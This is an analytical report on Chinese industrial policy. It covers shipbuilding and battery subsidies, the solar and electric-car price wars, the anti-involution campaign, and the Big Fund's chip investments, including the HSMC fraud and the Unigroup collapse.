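Choosing companies in this way can improve returns. Subsidising only the 56 most profitable yards would have returned 71 yuan for every 100 spent, compared with 37 for subsidising every yard. Limiting subsidies to existing yards gives nobody a reason to open a new one, and the best yards waste less of what they receive. But the economists could match 56 of the government's actual choices to their data, and only 31 of those were on the economists' list of the most profitable yards. State-owned companies made up 65% of the government's choices and 55% of the economists' list. The government's choices therefore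 presumably returned less than 71 yuan per 100.

Subsidies also return more when they are temporary. With steady demand and no entry subsidies, permanent support returned 47 yuan per 100 spent, temporary support returned 55, and temporary support for the most productive shipyards returned 75. The best length was three to five years, but China's support lasted more than a decade.

### Was profit the wrong test?

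Even the best of these policies returned less than it cost, but profit may not have been the aim. The government set targets for tonnage, and shipyards met the 2010 and 2015 targets years early. Production and investment subsidies look good when measured by revenue, since each yuan brought in about 1.5 yuan of sales, but entry subsidies do poorly even by this measure. Barwick and colleagues suggest that the added revenue explains why production and investment subsidies are popular with local officials. They link those officials' promotions to output targets, though the evidence that higher output wins promotion is weak.

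Cheaper shipping is a stronger argument for the subsidies, because China trades so much by sea. By a rough calculation in both papers, the subsidies lowered freight rates by about 6% for bulk carriers and 2% for container ships, which raised China's trade by $144 billion a year. The subsidies cost $11.3 billion a year. The economists did not estimate how much China gained from the extra trade, but a gain of about 8 cents per dollar would have covered that cost. China might have achieved the same gain for less money by helping shipowners buy from any country's yards, since most of the extra Chinese ships replaced ships that Japan or South Korea would have built.

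The subsidies may also have strengthened the navy. Deliveries of naval ships rose severalfold between 2006 and 2013, although the data are limited. Thirteen subsidiaries of two state-owned groups build most of these ships, often alongside commercial ones. Military needs could therefore justify supporting those yards, but they do little to justify 431 billion yuan for new entrants, most of which had no connection to the navy.

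Another possible aim was to drive foreign yards out of business and profit later. This had not happened by 2013. The few Japanese and South Korean yards that closed accounted for 1.6% of world production. China has since moved into ships that are harder to build, and it built 45% of new container ships between 2018 and 2022, up from 23% between 2006 and 2010. The study's data end too early to show whether subsidies contributed to this shift.

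### Batteries and learning by doing

Subsidies can also pay off if companies get better at making something by making more of it. Barwick and colleagues found no sign of this in Chinese shipbuilding, where most yards built simple ships with decades-old technology. Electric car batteries are a better test, because small impurities can ruin a batch and engineers have to adjust hundreds of settings.

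Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimate that a battery maker's unit cost falls by 9.2% each time its total past production doubles. At that rate, a $100 battery would cost about $62 after five doublings. Because battery makers keep their costs secret, the economists inferred those costs from car prices and car buyers' sensitivity to price. They also compared suppliers whose customers were in countries with generous electric-car subsidies with other suppliers, since the first group gained experience faster for reasons unrelated to its efficiency.

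A version from January 2025 put the rate at 7.5%, so the exact number is uncertain. In that version, learning explained about 36% of the fall in battery costs from 2013 to 2020, and general technological progress another 40%. Without learning, subsidies to car buyers would have raised worldwide sales by 30%. Subsidies and learning together raised sales by 170%, because cheaper batteries brought in more buyers, whose purchases made batteries cheaper again. China kept about 93% of the worldwide gains from its buyer subsidies, since it imported few electric cars and made most of its batteries at home. In shipbuilding, by contrast, foreign customers got most of the benefit.

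China also had a white list for batteries. Between 2016 and 2019, a car qualified for the buyer subsidy only if its battery came from an approved domestic maker. This raised prices for Chinese drivers and cost other countries $5.9 billion, but it concentrated orders on a few Chinese suppliers. The two largest, CATL and BYD, cut their costs faster than Panasonic and Samsung, according to SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*. The rule worked partly because battery makers still had a lot to learn. If China had introduced it five years later, Chinese consumers would have lost more than Chinese battery makers gained.

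Learning does not justify helping as many companies as possible, because entry subsidies can slow learning by dividing production among more companies. On average, battery makers seem to learn far more from their own production than from anyone else's, though small ones depend more on what others have learned. If eight companies divide the market equally and learn nothing from each other, each one's costs are about a third higher than a single producer's would be, because its cumulative production is three doublings behind.

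There is also some evidence that support encourages invention. *Industrial Policies and Innovation* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that a 10% increase in financial incentives for carmakers and battery producers led to about 4% more electric-car innovation. The data cover the global industry, so the result is not specific to China.

### Do subsidies go to better companies?

Batteries could be an exception, so it helps to look at companies in general. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) studied the cash subsidies that companies on China's stock exchanges reported between 2007 and 2018, which grew from $4 billion to $29 billion a year. Their stated purposes ranged from major research projects to "national unity", and the economists used a language model to sort them into seven types.

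Less productive companies tended to receive more money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies for research or new equipment showed no benefit to productivity. Employment did rise, though VoxChina describes the increase as slight and perhaps temporary. The rise suggests that officials often used the money to protect jobs.

The study cannot show that subsidies made companies less productive. If officials rescue companies that are already in trouble, those companies would grow slowly whether or not the rescue helped. The study also covers only cash subsidies and mostly mature companies. Branstetter and colleagues cite conflicting research on young technology companies. Two studies of a national fund for small technology companies found gains in patents, exports or productivity, while a third, using the fund's internal records, found no effect on patents, survival or venture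 funding.

The type of support is a better guide to an industry's future than the total amount. Entry subsidies tend to produce many small companies and idle capacity. Support that grows with sales or investment is more likely to reach strong companies, and it works best early on, while costs still fall quickly with experience. Most Chinese industries receive both. In shipbuilding, the combination helped weak companies enter the industry and stay in it.

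## How did the price wars in solar panels and electric cars start, and what came of them?

Both price wars started after companies and cities built more factories during a boom than demand could support. Manufacturers then cut prices to keep the factories running. By Xie's figures, China now makes 80% of the world's solar products and more than 60% of its electric cars. But China's main solar makers are in their third year of losses, and in September 2026 its car industry had its lowest monthly profit margin on record.

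### Solar panels

China's solar makers had already been through a smaller glut. In the 2000s, European subsidies for solar power created a market, and Chinese cities helped local companies build factories to supply it. European governments began to cut those subsidies around 2010, but new factories kept opening. Prices collapsed, and in 2013 the main subsidiary of Suntech, which had recently been the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt. China then subsidised solar farms at home, which gave the surviving companies new customers.

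The second boom followed Xi's promise in September 2020 that China would be carbon neutral before 2060. Orders for panels jumped, and makers ran short of polysilicon, the purified silicon they make into wafers, then cells, then panels. Its price passed 300,000 yuan a tonne in 2022, according to The Paper's *光伏上游“自杀式”价格战迎终局* (2026). This was several times the production cost, so new companies rushed in and provinces competed to host them.

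By the end of 2024, the world's factories, most of them in China, could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year, while customers installed about 600. Panel prices fell from nearly 2 yuan per watt in 2022 to about 0.7 yuan. The price of polysilicon fell by almost 90%, to 31,000 yuan a tonne in July 2026.

For most of that fall, the price was still above cost. Most makers spend a little over 40,000 yuan to produce a tonne of polysilicon, including equipment and overheads. So about 260,000 yuan of the 270,000-yuan fall reflected the end of the shortage and cheaper production. The last 9,000 yuan or so took the price below cost and made the business unprofitable.

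The six main solar companies lost a combined total of about 33 billion yuan in 2024. Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* reports that they lost 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and its year-on-year comparisons imply a loss of about 26 billion in the same months of 2025. Their quarterly loss shrank from about 8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 to 7 billion in the third.

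All six are still in business, partly because a factory can bring in cash while reporting a loss. Of the six, TCL Zhonghuan said prices were close to cash costs, which leave out wear on equipment, and Jinko's operations brought in 3.1 billion yuan in cash in the third quarter while it reported a loss of 170 million. Lenders are also exposed, since five of the six have debts worth more than 75% of their assets. Smaller companies have found it harder to survive. By mid-2025, China's solar industry association had counted more than 40 that had gone bankrupt, left the stock exchange or sold themselves since the start of 2024.

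### The attempt to close polysilicon plants

Polysilicon should be the easiest part of the solar industry to shrink. Fewer than 20 companies in the world make it, and the top five or six have more than 80% of the capacity, as Liu Hanyuan, chairman of Tongwei, the largest loss-maker, points out in Yicai's *刘汉元：多晶硅行业最有条件“反内卷”成功* (2026). If they agreed to produce less, every later stage would have to slow down.

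In 2025 the leading polysilicon makers planned a joint company that would buy up surplus plants. The plan, along with hopes of government action, helped raise the polysilicon price from 34,400 yuan a tonne in July to 53,200 in September. Wafer and panel makers had to pay more for polysilicon while their own prices stayed low. In January 2026 the market regulator summoned the polysilicon makers after complaints that the joint company would control output and divide the market according to how much each member invested. By July the price had fallen 42% from its September level.

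In August, eight polysilicon makers with more than 80% of the industry's capacity tried again, promising not to sell below full cost and to report each other for doing so. To avoid another accusation of price-fixing, each factory calculates its own minimum price using an industry accounting standard published in July. The pledge also covers bids for contracts (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). But a company that also makes panels can keep the pledge and cut its panel prices instead.

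The early results are mixed. *大全能源反内卷见效 价格回暖叠加AIDC第二曲线* (2026), an upbeat investment note on the finance site CFi, reports that Daqo, one of the eight, sold polysilicon for an average of 27.75 yuan a kilogram in the third quarter, less than the 39.76 yuan it cost to make. The note puts the market price in early November at 43 yuan a kilogram, about the pledged minimum.

Weak demand could undermine the recovery. China installed 110 gigawatts of solar power in the first nine months of 2026, down 54% from a year earlier, when developers rushed to finish projects before a change in electricity pricing. Liu estimates that the industry uses only about half its capacity, and he says the effort to restrain competition has had no marked effect so far.

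### Electric cars

China began subsidising electric-car buyers around 2010 and later made the cars a national priority in its Made in China 2025 plan. Roughly 500 ventures registered to make them between 2015 and 2019, and about 400 had closed by 2023. Many never sold a car, so the count reflects how easy it was to start a company more than how many factories competed. Most of the closures came before the price war, as founders ran out of money and the government raised its technical requirements and reduced the subsidy.

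The national subsidy for buyers ended in December 2022. By then the market depended on it less, and annual sales of new energy vehicles had risen from about 1.4 million in 2020 to 6.9 million in 2022. Buyers were still exempt from purchase tax through 2025, and Rhodium Group reports that they pay half the normal rate in 2026 and 2027.

Tesla started the electric-car price war by cutting its Chinese prices in October 2022 and again in January 2023, when the cheapest Model 3 went from 265,900 to 229,900 yuan. Dozens of other makers followed. BYD, which makes its own batteries, used its low costs to go further. In February 2024 it offered a plug-in hybrid saloon at 79,800 yuan to take customers from petrol cars, and in May 2025 it cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34%.

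Carmakers passed some of the pressure to their suppliers by paying late, often with IOUs. Suppose a carmaker buys 100 billion yuan of parts a year and pays after 180 days. It always owes its suppliers about 49 billion yuan, in effect an interest-free loan. If it has to pay after 60 days, it owes only about 16 billion and must find the other 33 billion elsewhere. In June 2025, 17 carmakers promised to pay within 60 days.

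BYD outsold Tesla in battery-electric cars in 2025, by about 2.26 million to 1.64 million. It made a net profit of 32.6 billion yuan, or 4.1% of revenue, according to the Economic Observer's *汽车大战* (2026). The start-up Li Auto made a net profit of 1% of revenue, and its rival Xpeng lost 1.1 billion yuan. Toyota made more profit than 18 listed Chinese carmakers combined.

Rising exports have masked a weak home market. Chinese companies sold 7.45 million new energy vehicles in the first half of 2026, 7% more than a year earlier, but exports more than doubled to 2.36 million. Sales inside China therefore fell by about 13%. Beijing was worried enough about the surplus that three regulators issued guidelines in September urging carmakers to avoid sharp price swings abroad (Yu 2026, *Beijing Tells Carmakers to Curb Price Wars, Strengthen Overseas Compliance*).

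*China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition* (Shu, 2026) argues that the price war is cooling and that parts suppliers are getting some relief. That doesn't fit well with carmakers' behavior at the time. Tesla had just cut prices again, by 5,000 yuan on the Model 3, and Gasgoo's *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes* (2026) describes companies that know the discounts hurt them but are afraid to be the first to stop.

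The industry's profit margin also fell, from 4.3% in 2024 to 4.1% in 2025 and 3.3% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry*. In September it was 1.4%. Price cuts are only part of the reason, because oil, metals and chips have also become more expensive. Most of the start-ups closed within about eight years, but the price war among the survivors is still going after nearly four years.

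### Subsidies, rivals and learning

Subsidies were only part of the cause of the solar glut. Polysilicon was selling for several times its cost, which would have attracted too many factories in any country. Cheap land and credit made the rush larger and slowed the closures that should have followed. In cars, the buyer subsidy helped create the market, but the price war began as that subsidy was ending. Tesla, an American company, started it, though it too had received land and bank loans on good terms in Shanghai.

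Some of the price cuts also reflect lower manufacturing costs. The Economic Observer reports that a Chinese battery-electric car costs at least 30% less to make than an equivalent one in a rich country, and credits complete local supply chains, large factories, better processes and automation. Subsidies paid for some of that scale, and battery makers then lowered their costs as they gained experience. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributed to the price war.

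Customers in China and abroad gained most. Builders of solar farms got panels for about a third of the 2022 price, and drivers got cheaper cars. BYD gained too. The losers include the solar companies' shareholders, the local governments that backed failed start-ups, and most car dealers, who now lose money. Price cuts have also left parts suppliers with less to spend on research.

### The anti-involution campaign

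The Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, warned against involution in July 2024, and the campaign against it grew during 2025. The campaign relies mainly on rules about how companies compete. A revised competition law, adopted in June 2025, requires online platforms to set fair-competition rules and act against violations, according to the Shanghai government's *Lawmakers adopt revised law on fair market practices* (2025). The law also bars large companies from imposing unreasonable payment terms on small ones.

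A change to the Price Law has taken longer. The law's current rule on below-cost pricing covers goods, and a draft from July 2025 would extend it to services, including access to AI models. According to China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition*, the draft would ban selling below cost "for the purpose of crowding out competitors or monopolizing the market", except for perishable, seasonal or surplus stock. A solar maker that sells at a loss to keep its plant running may have no such purpose, so the ban could miss much of the problem. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, concluded that the draft would do little about price wars in cars and solar.

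Trivium thought the change could become law in early 2026 at the earliest, but the State Council, China's cabinet, didn't send it to the legislature until October, according to JRJ's *国务院常务会议* (2026). A month earlier, the market regulator was still working on a separate rule against selling below cost, National Business Daily's *市场监管总局* (2026) reports.

Regulators have so far acted more firmly against online platforms than against manufacturers. Economic Information Daily's *价格法修改在即* (2026) describes the results that the market regulator listed in July 2026 for the first half of the year. The largest penalty was 3.6 billion yuan for seven platforms that tolerated "ghost" takeaway sellers on their apps, an offence that has little to do with price wars. Regulators have mostly called carmakers to meetings, such as one in October 2026 where four government departments urged them to resist irrational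 competition.

In the solar industry, new limits on energy use should force out the least efficient plants, and a common accounting standard gives regulators a way to prove that a company is selling below cost, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). The government has also reduced tax rebates on exports of panels and batteries. But it finances new equipment for mature industries, which can add the capacity it is trying to limit.

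### Prices, profits and capacity in late 2026

Officials say the campaign is working. In November 2026, the Economic Daily's *依法依规治理低价无序竞争* (2026) said that some of the worst-affected industries were moving beyond simple price wars and recovering their profits. National figures seem consistent with this. Industrial profits rose 16% in the first ten months of the year, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *2026年1—10月份全国规模以上工业企业利润增长16.0%* (2026). Factory prices were 5.7% higher in October than a year earlier, after more than three years of decline, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's producer prices top forecasts in October*.

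The campaign probably deserves little of the credit. Factory prices began to recover when the Iran war started in late February and made energy more expensive. Electronics makers, which are selling memory chips and other equipment for AI data centres, contributed 9.7 of the 16 percentage points of profit growth, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). Producers of copper, aluminium and similar metals added another 4.6. Carmakers' profits fell 26% over the same ten months, and profits in electrical machinery, which includes solar equipment and batteries, fell 8%.

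Factories are not much busier either. Industry used 73.1% of its capacity in the third quarter, according to the bureau's *2026年三季度全国规模以上工业产能利用率为73.1%* (2026), and carmakers used only 66.2%. Caixin's *三季度工业产能利用率微升至73.1%* (2026) reports that the carmakers' rate was their lowest in ten quarters, while industries related to solar and batteries had recovered somewhat from their low.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
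|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon price per tonne | 53,200 yuan (September 2025) | About 43,000 yuan (early November 2026) | The Paper; CFi |
| Combined loss of six solar makers | About 26 billion yuan (January to September 2025) | About 25 billion yuan (January to September 2026) | Yicai Global |
| Car industry profit margin | 4.1% (2025) | 3.3% (January to September 2026) | Yicai Global |
| Industrial capacity in use | 74.6% (third quarter of 2025) | 73.1% (third quarter of 2026) | National Bureau of Statistics |

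Car prices stopped falling in October after three months of decline, according to Xinhua's *China's PPI continues monthly rise on higher energy prices* (2026). One flat month doesn't show that the price war is over.

### Why it was easier to close steel mills and coal mines

China has cut capacity successfully before. In 2016 the central government set out to close 100 to 150 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity within five years, and it reached the higher figure in 2018. It also closed about 800 million tonnes of coal-mining capacity in three years. Prices recovered, and mills and mines returned to profit.

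The earlier campaign was much blunter than today's. Beijing gave each province a quota of closures and judged local officials on whether they met it, according to Rhodium Group. This gave governors who would normally protect a local mill a career reason to shut it. The central government also provided 100 billion yuan to help displaced workers and supported steel company mergers with credit and public money. Rhodium Group finds that the current campaign has largely dropped binding targets and that fewer companies are merging.

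Steel and coal were also easier to cut because state-owned companies produced much of the output and officials could pick out old, small and polluting plants. Most solar and electric-car factories are new and belong to private companies, so a rule against outdated plants closes few of them. The chemical industry has the same problem. An April 2026 plan targets plants more than 20 years old, but only 5 to 6% of China's capacity for two common plastics is that old. Beijing is also reluctant to order large closures in solar power and electric cars because it regards them as industries of the future.

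Even the steel campaign had help from a housing boom that raised demand, and the campaign's benefits did not last. Steel output grew to more than a billion tonnes in 2020, but the housing market then slumped. By the third quarter of 2026, mills were using 75% of their capacity, and their profits fell 14% in the first ten months of that year.

### Was the waste the price of leadership?

Even a critic such as Xie accepts that wasteful competition at home can end in "supremacy abroad". That supremacy justifies the waste only if the extra factories and failed companies helped to produce the winners, and if it is worth more to China than it cost, whether in profits, energy security or cheaper goods.

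Electric cars fit this argument fairly well. Nobody could have known in 2015 which start-ups would survive, and the wave of new companies included Xpeng, Li Auto and NIO. Competition also forced the survivors to cut costs and release new models quickly, and China now exports millions of cars that reduce their owners' dependence on oil. However, BYD was making cars long before the rush, and it is hard to see how it benefited from hundreds of ventures that never sold a car. Fewer entrants might have produced much the same leaders for less money. Profits are also small so far, and foreign drivers now receive a large share of the benefit.

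The argument is weaker for solar panels. Chinese companies already made about 70% of the world's panels in 2020, so the factories that opened in the boom after that cannot have won them that share. The glut may keep foreign competitors out, since nobody can match Chinese prices without tariffs or subsidies, but Chinese companies would eventually have to charge more to profit from that. Polysilicon makers raised their price in 2025, but it fell below cost again within a year.

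## How much of the money in China's chip funds was wasted?

China's chip funds probably wasted much less money than the highest estimate suggests, though nobody has published a full account. Failed chip plants seem to have cost between $3 billion and $23 billion, and much of that came from local governments, not the national chip fund. The national fund's best-known investments are now very profitable, but a worldwide shortage of memory chips explains most of the recent jump in their profits.

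### How the Big Fund works

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, invests state money in chip companies. *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) reports that the finance ministry has the largest stake in the fund's current phase, and that other investors include state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments.

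The state cannot get a grant back, but the Big Fund receives shares, which it can sell. Sometimes these are shares in a single manufacturing subsidiary. For example, the Big Fund and four other investors owned 49% of a Beijing subsidiary of SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Cao (2026) reports that SMIC bought them out in June 2026 with new SMIC shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion), which made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder. At SMIC's Shanghai share price on 12 November, the new shares issued to all five investors would be worth about 61 billion yuan.

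| Phase | Money raised | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| I (2014) | 138.7 billion yuan | Building chip factories |
| II (2019) | 204.1 billion yuan | More factories, and more support for their suppliers |
| III (2024) | 344 billion yuan | Equipment, materials, AI chips and advanced packaging |

The first phase put 60 to 70% of its money into chip manufacturing and only about 1% each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce (2025). The second phase spread its money more widely as the United States began to restrict what Chinese chipmakers could buy, but its largest single investment was still $1.5 billion in SMIC.

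TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) reports that the third phase has shifted from factories for older types of chip towards AI processors, manufacturing equipment and advanced packaging, which connects several chips so that they work as one. When the phase began, analysts cited by Chinascope expected it to support high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors. It has since put 450 million yuan into Piotech Jianke, which develops machines for stacking such chips. Piotech Jianke's revenue was only 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025, so it is too early to tell whether the investment will pay off.

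Local governments often follow with their own money. TrendForce reports that in July 2026 Shenzhen launched a 10 billion yuan fund for chips and related industries, and that Wuhan launched a large one too. A district of Wuhan had earlier funded the industry's most notorious failure.

### How HSMC persuaded a district government

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) announced a plant worth about 130 billion yuan ($20 billion) but never sold a chip. Much of the public evidence comes from one investigation by the Chinese business site 36Kr. *Billion Dollar Heist* (Qiu, Su and Boyd) and *Out of bargaining chips* (Gan) present that investigation in English.

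HSMC's founder called himself Cao Shan and carried business cards identifying him as a vice president of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. His real name was Bao Enbao, he had only a primary school education, and TSMC had no vice president called Cao Shan. One of his partners, Li Xueyan, had sold liquor and traditional medicine and opened a restaurant. Bao tried Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing without success before Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, agreed to join him in November 2017.

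Competition between cities helps a fraudster because he needs only one of them to back him. If each city independently has an 80% chance of detecting the fraud and he tries five, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss it. His project will also tend to end up wherever officials check least carefully.

Dongxihu wanted a chip industry partly because another Wuhan district already had Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes memory chips for phones and computers. Bao's offer also looked cheap. The district would pay 200 million yuan for a 10% stake, and the founders would pay 1.8 billion for the rest. The founders never paid, and they encouraged rumours that they had relatives in high office. In 2018 Hubei province listed HSMC as a key project, and by March 2019 the district had put in another 8 billion yuan.

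HSMC hired a credible technical team only after that. In June 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research at TSMC, after promising a recruiter 1 million yuan to bring him in. Other engineers followed. Chiang's reputation helped the company buy an advanced lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. ASML's inspectors said HSMC's engineers were the best team they had seen in mainland China. The machine arrived in December 2019, and a month later HSMC mortgaged it, still unused, for 580 million yuan.

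By then the engineers had realised that the factory was unusable. To save time, Bao had copied the plans of another company's old plant and hired a contractor that had never built a chip factory. The ceiling was too low for the lithography machine. Chiang resigned in June 2020, and a month later the district announced that the project had run out of money.

City records show that HSMC had received 15.3 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) in investment by the end of 2019. 36Kr estimated that if all of this had arrived in cash, HSMC should still have had 12.4 billion yuan after paying its known costs, but it had little more than 10 million. Some of the spending went to a consultancy run by Li's brother, which paid engineers to write up their former employers' technology and sold the documents to HSMC.

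### Unigroup and the corruption cases

Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company majority-owned by Tsinghua University, failed because it used short-term debt to buy businesses that would take years to earn back their price. Its assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019 (Qin 2025, *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*). It bought two phone-chip designers, a French component maker and 51% of H3C, which sells computing equipment to businesses. It also helped build YMTC.

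This worked only while Unigroup could keep borrowing to repay old debts. The university began selling its stake in 2018, and lenders lost confidence once they could no longer count on its support. Unigroup could not issue new bonds from March 2019 and defaulted in November 2020. The investment firms Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital took it over in July 2022 after a bankruptcy restructuring.

That month, investigators detained Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo. In May 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and for steering business to associates. The court put the losses at about 1.4 billion yuan, less than 0.5% of Unigroup's assets in 2019, so Zhao's crimes can't explain the collapse. Some of the deals concerned construction around YMTC, one of China's most successful chipmakers, so corruption in a project doesn't mean the project failed.

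Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) describes the case as part of a 2022 crackdown centred on the Big Fund. Lim reports that the authorities also investigated the fund's head and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024. Bribery can cost much more than the bribe, because a manager who takes 10 million yuan might invest a billion in a worse company. Nobody has published an estimate of that cost for the Big Fund.

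### Announced, promised and spent

Estimates of the losses on failed plants differ by a factor of more than 20. The Wall Street Journal found at least $2.3 billion spent on six failed projects, while Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions* puts the cost of about a dozen plants at $50 billion to $100 billion.

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. A company announces the total cost of a plant, investors promise part of it, and the company receives and spends even less. The Tom's Hardware estimate relies heavily on announced totals.

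| Project | Announced | Known to have been paid in or spent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigroup memory plant, Chengdu | $24 billion | Unknown | Unigroup dropped it in 2022 |
| HSMC, Wuhan | $19 billion | $2.4 billion | The district took it over |
| GlobalFoundries, Chengdu | $10 billion | About $1 billion | Stood empty for five years until another chipmaker took the site |
| Rescue of a memory-chip maker, Huaian | $2.8 billion | Unknown | The buyer failed to provide the promised funds |

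These four projects make up $56 billion of the roughly $75 billion that Tom's Hardware lists, but they are known to have spent only about $3.4 billion. If the other five projects with a listed amount spent everything they announced, the total would still be about $23 billion. That total leaves out whatever Unigroup spent in Chengdu and three projects with no listed amount, two of which never got beyond plans.

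The Wall Street Journal's figure looks too low, since 36Kr reports that HSMC alone received slightly more. The true cost may also include failures that were never made public. An investor told 36Kr that when local governments discover a fraud, they tend to absorb the loss and stop talking about it.

The Big Fund has raised about 687 billion yuan ($96 billion) over its three phases. Calculating its failure rate would require knowing what it paid for each stake and what the stake is worth now. Dividing the losses by the total raised would not give that rate, because the losses include cases like HSMC, which spent the district's money, and GlobalFoundries, an American company with its own plans.

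### The companies that succeeded

The Big Fund owns parts of China's three leading chip manufacturers: SMIC, YMTC and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in Hefei.

| Company | Main product | World position | Latest profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Chips made to other companies' designs | Second among companies that only do this, by 2025 sales | $428 million (third quarter of 2026) |
| YMTC | NAND flash, which stores files | Third, with 14% of shipments (second quarter of 2026) | 33.4 billion yuan (first quarter of 2026) |
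| CXMT | DRAM, a computer's working memory | Fourth, with 9% of revenue (third quarter of 2026) | 131 to 132.5 billion yuan (forecast for January to September 2026) |

SMIC's ranking comes from *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026). SMIC's third-quarter revenue rose 34% from a year earlier to $3.19 billion, and it used 97.3% of its capacity, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (凤凰网, 2026). Chinese industry as a whole used 73.1%, so SMIC does not have the idle factories that solar and car makers have. In 2023 it made a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone, which surprised American officials who thought export controls had made that impossible. In 2024 it was reportedly working on a more advanced 5-nanometre chip.

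YMTC has reached 267 layers of memory cells, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC Prepares Shanghai IPO for AI NAND Pivot* (2026). Its profit in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded its combined profit from all previous years, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026).

Most of that jump came from prices. *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026) reports that YMTC's average price was 173% higher than in 2025. At 2025 prices, its parent company's revenue that quarter would have been about 17 billion yuan instead of 47 billion, slightly more than in an average quarter of 2025. Production cost about 11 billion, so without the shortage YMTC would probably still have covered that cost, but with a much smaller profit.

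CXMT's turnaround is even sharper. *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (Li, 2026) reports that the company made a loss in the first nine months of 2025. A year later it kept almost 90% of its sales revenue after production costs, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). Worldwide DRAM revenue had risen 369% in a year, mainly because of higher prices, but CXMT's revenue rose 613% and its market share went from 5% to 9%. Its president credits new capacity and faster production as well as prices, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026).

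The state benefits as a shareholder. The second phase of the Big Fund holds about 8.7% of CXMT, so its share of CXMT's profit over nine months would be around 11.5 billion yuan. The first two phases together hold more than 23% of YMTC. But memory prices have always moved in cycles, and these stakes would look much less valuable after a slump.

### What China still cannot make

China still depends on foreign companies for the most advanced lithography machines. ASML makes the best ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the United States has pressed its allies not to sell advanced equipment to China. YMTC is on an American blacklist that limits its access to advanced tools, which could slow its progress even as it makes record profits.

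China is also behind in HBM, which AI processors need in large quantities. Samsung and the other leading memory makers are expanding production of the newest type, HBM4, and 박 cites a forecast that this could reduce CXMT's market share.

The Big Fund's early choices probably made the equipment problem worse. A chip factory full of foreign machines adds to output quickly, but it depends on the machines' makers for repairs and upgrades. Because the fund initially put only about 1% of its money into toolmakers, China had few alternatives when the United States cut off supplies. More money for toolmakers in 2014 might not have produced a rival to ASML by now, but it would have given them a five-year head start on the fund's second phase. Underfunding them may have cost China more than HSMC did, but a count of failed plants would not include that loss.

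### Did the money work, or did the export controls?

Critics of American export controls argue that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers by forcing Chinese customers to buy from them. Linghao Bao of the consultancy Trivium China told Lim that the controls make companies more willing to look for domestic alternatives. Chinese customers now provide 90.8% of SMIC's revenue, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). If the critics are right, the Big Fund's investments succeeded because the controls removed foreign competition.

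The dates don't support the strongest version of this argument. The Big Fund began in 2014, and YMTC and CXMT started in 2016. The United States blacklisted SMIC in December 2020 and YMTC in December 2022. By then YMTC already made competitive chips and was on course to challenge foreign memory makers, and Lim says the blacklisting derailed it. The controls therefore cannot have created YMTC, and at first they hurt it.

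They don't fit the timing of the memory makers' profits either. Chinese companies had good reason to prefer domestic chips from 2020 onwards, but CXMT was still losing money in 2025. It became profitable during a worldwide shortage that also raised profits at Samsung and SK Hynix. Protected demand may have helped CXMT find customers and gain experience before then, but it wasn't enough to make the company profitable.

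The argument works better for SMIC, which makes the sort of advanced processor that Huawei could no longer buy from TSMC. SMIC's factories are nearly full even though its technology is behind TSMC's. But 90.8% is weak evidence by itself, because SMIC might have sold mostly to Chinese customers anyway.

The state's money also could not have produced today's results alone. It paid for factories and years of losses, while export controls gave some Chinese customers a reason to accept less advanced chips. The controls also gave Beijing a reason to spend more, and the third phase of the Big Fund raised slightly more than the first two combined. Ma's article in the state-owned Global Times cites industry observers who say the switch to Chinese chips is now irreversible, whatever Washington does. That claim hasn't really been tested, because chips are scarce and buyers will take them from almost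 anyone.

The controls don't explain most of the failures either. HSMC collapsed even though it got its ASML machine, GlobalFoundries gave up in 2018 because of its own financial troubles, and Unigroup ran out of credit. The clearest exception is Fujian Jinhua, a DRAM maker that Washington blacklisted after it obtained technology stolen from the American company Micron. Fujian Jinhua still formally exists but cannot buy the tools it needs to develop new chips.

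### When does a failed investment count as waste?

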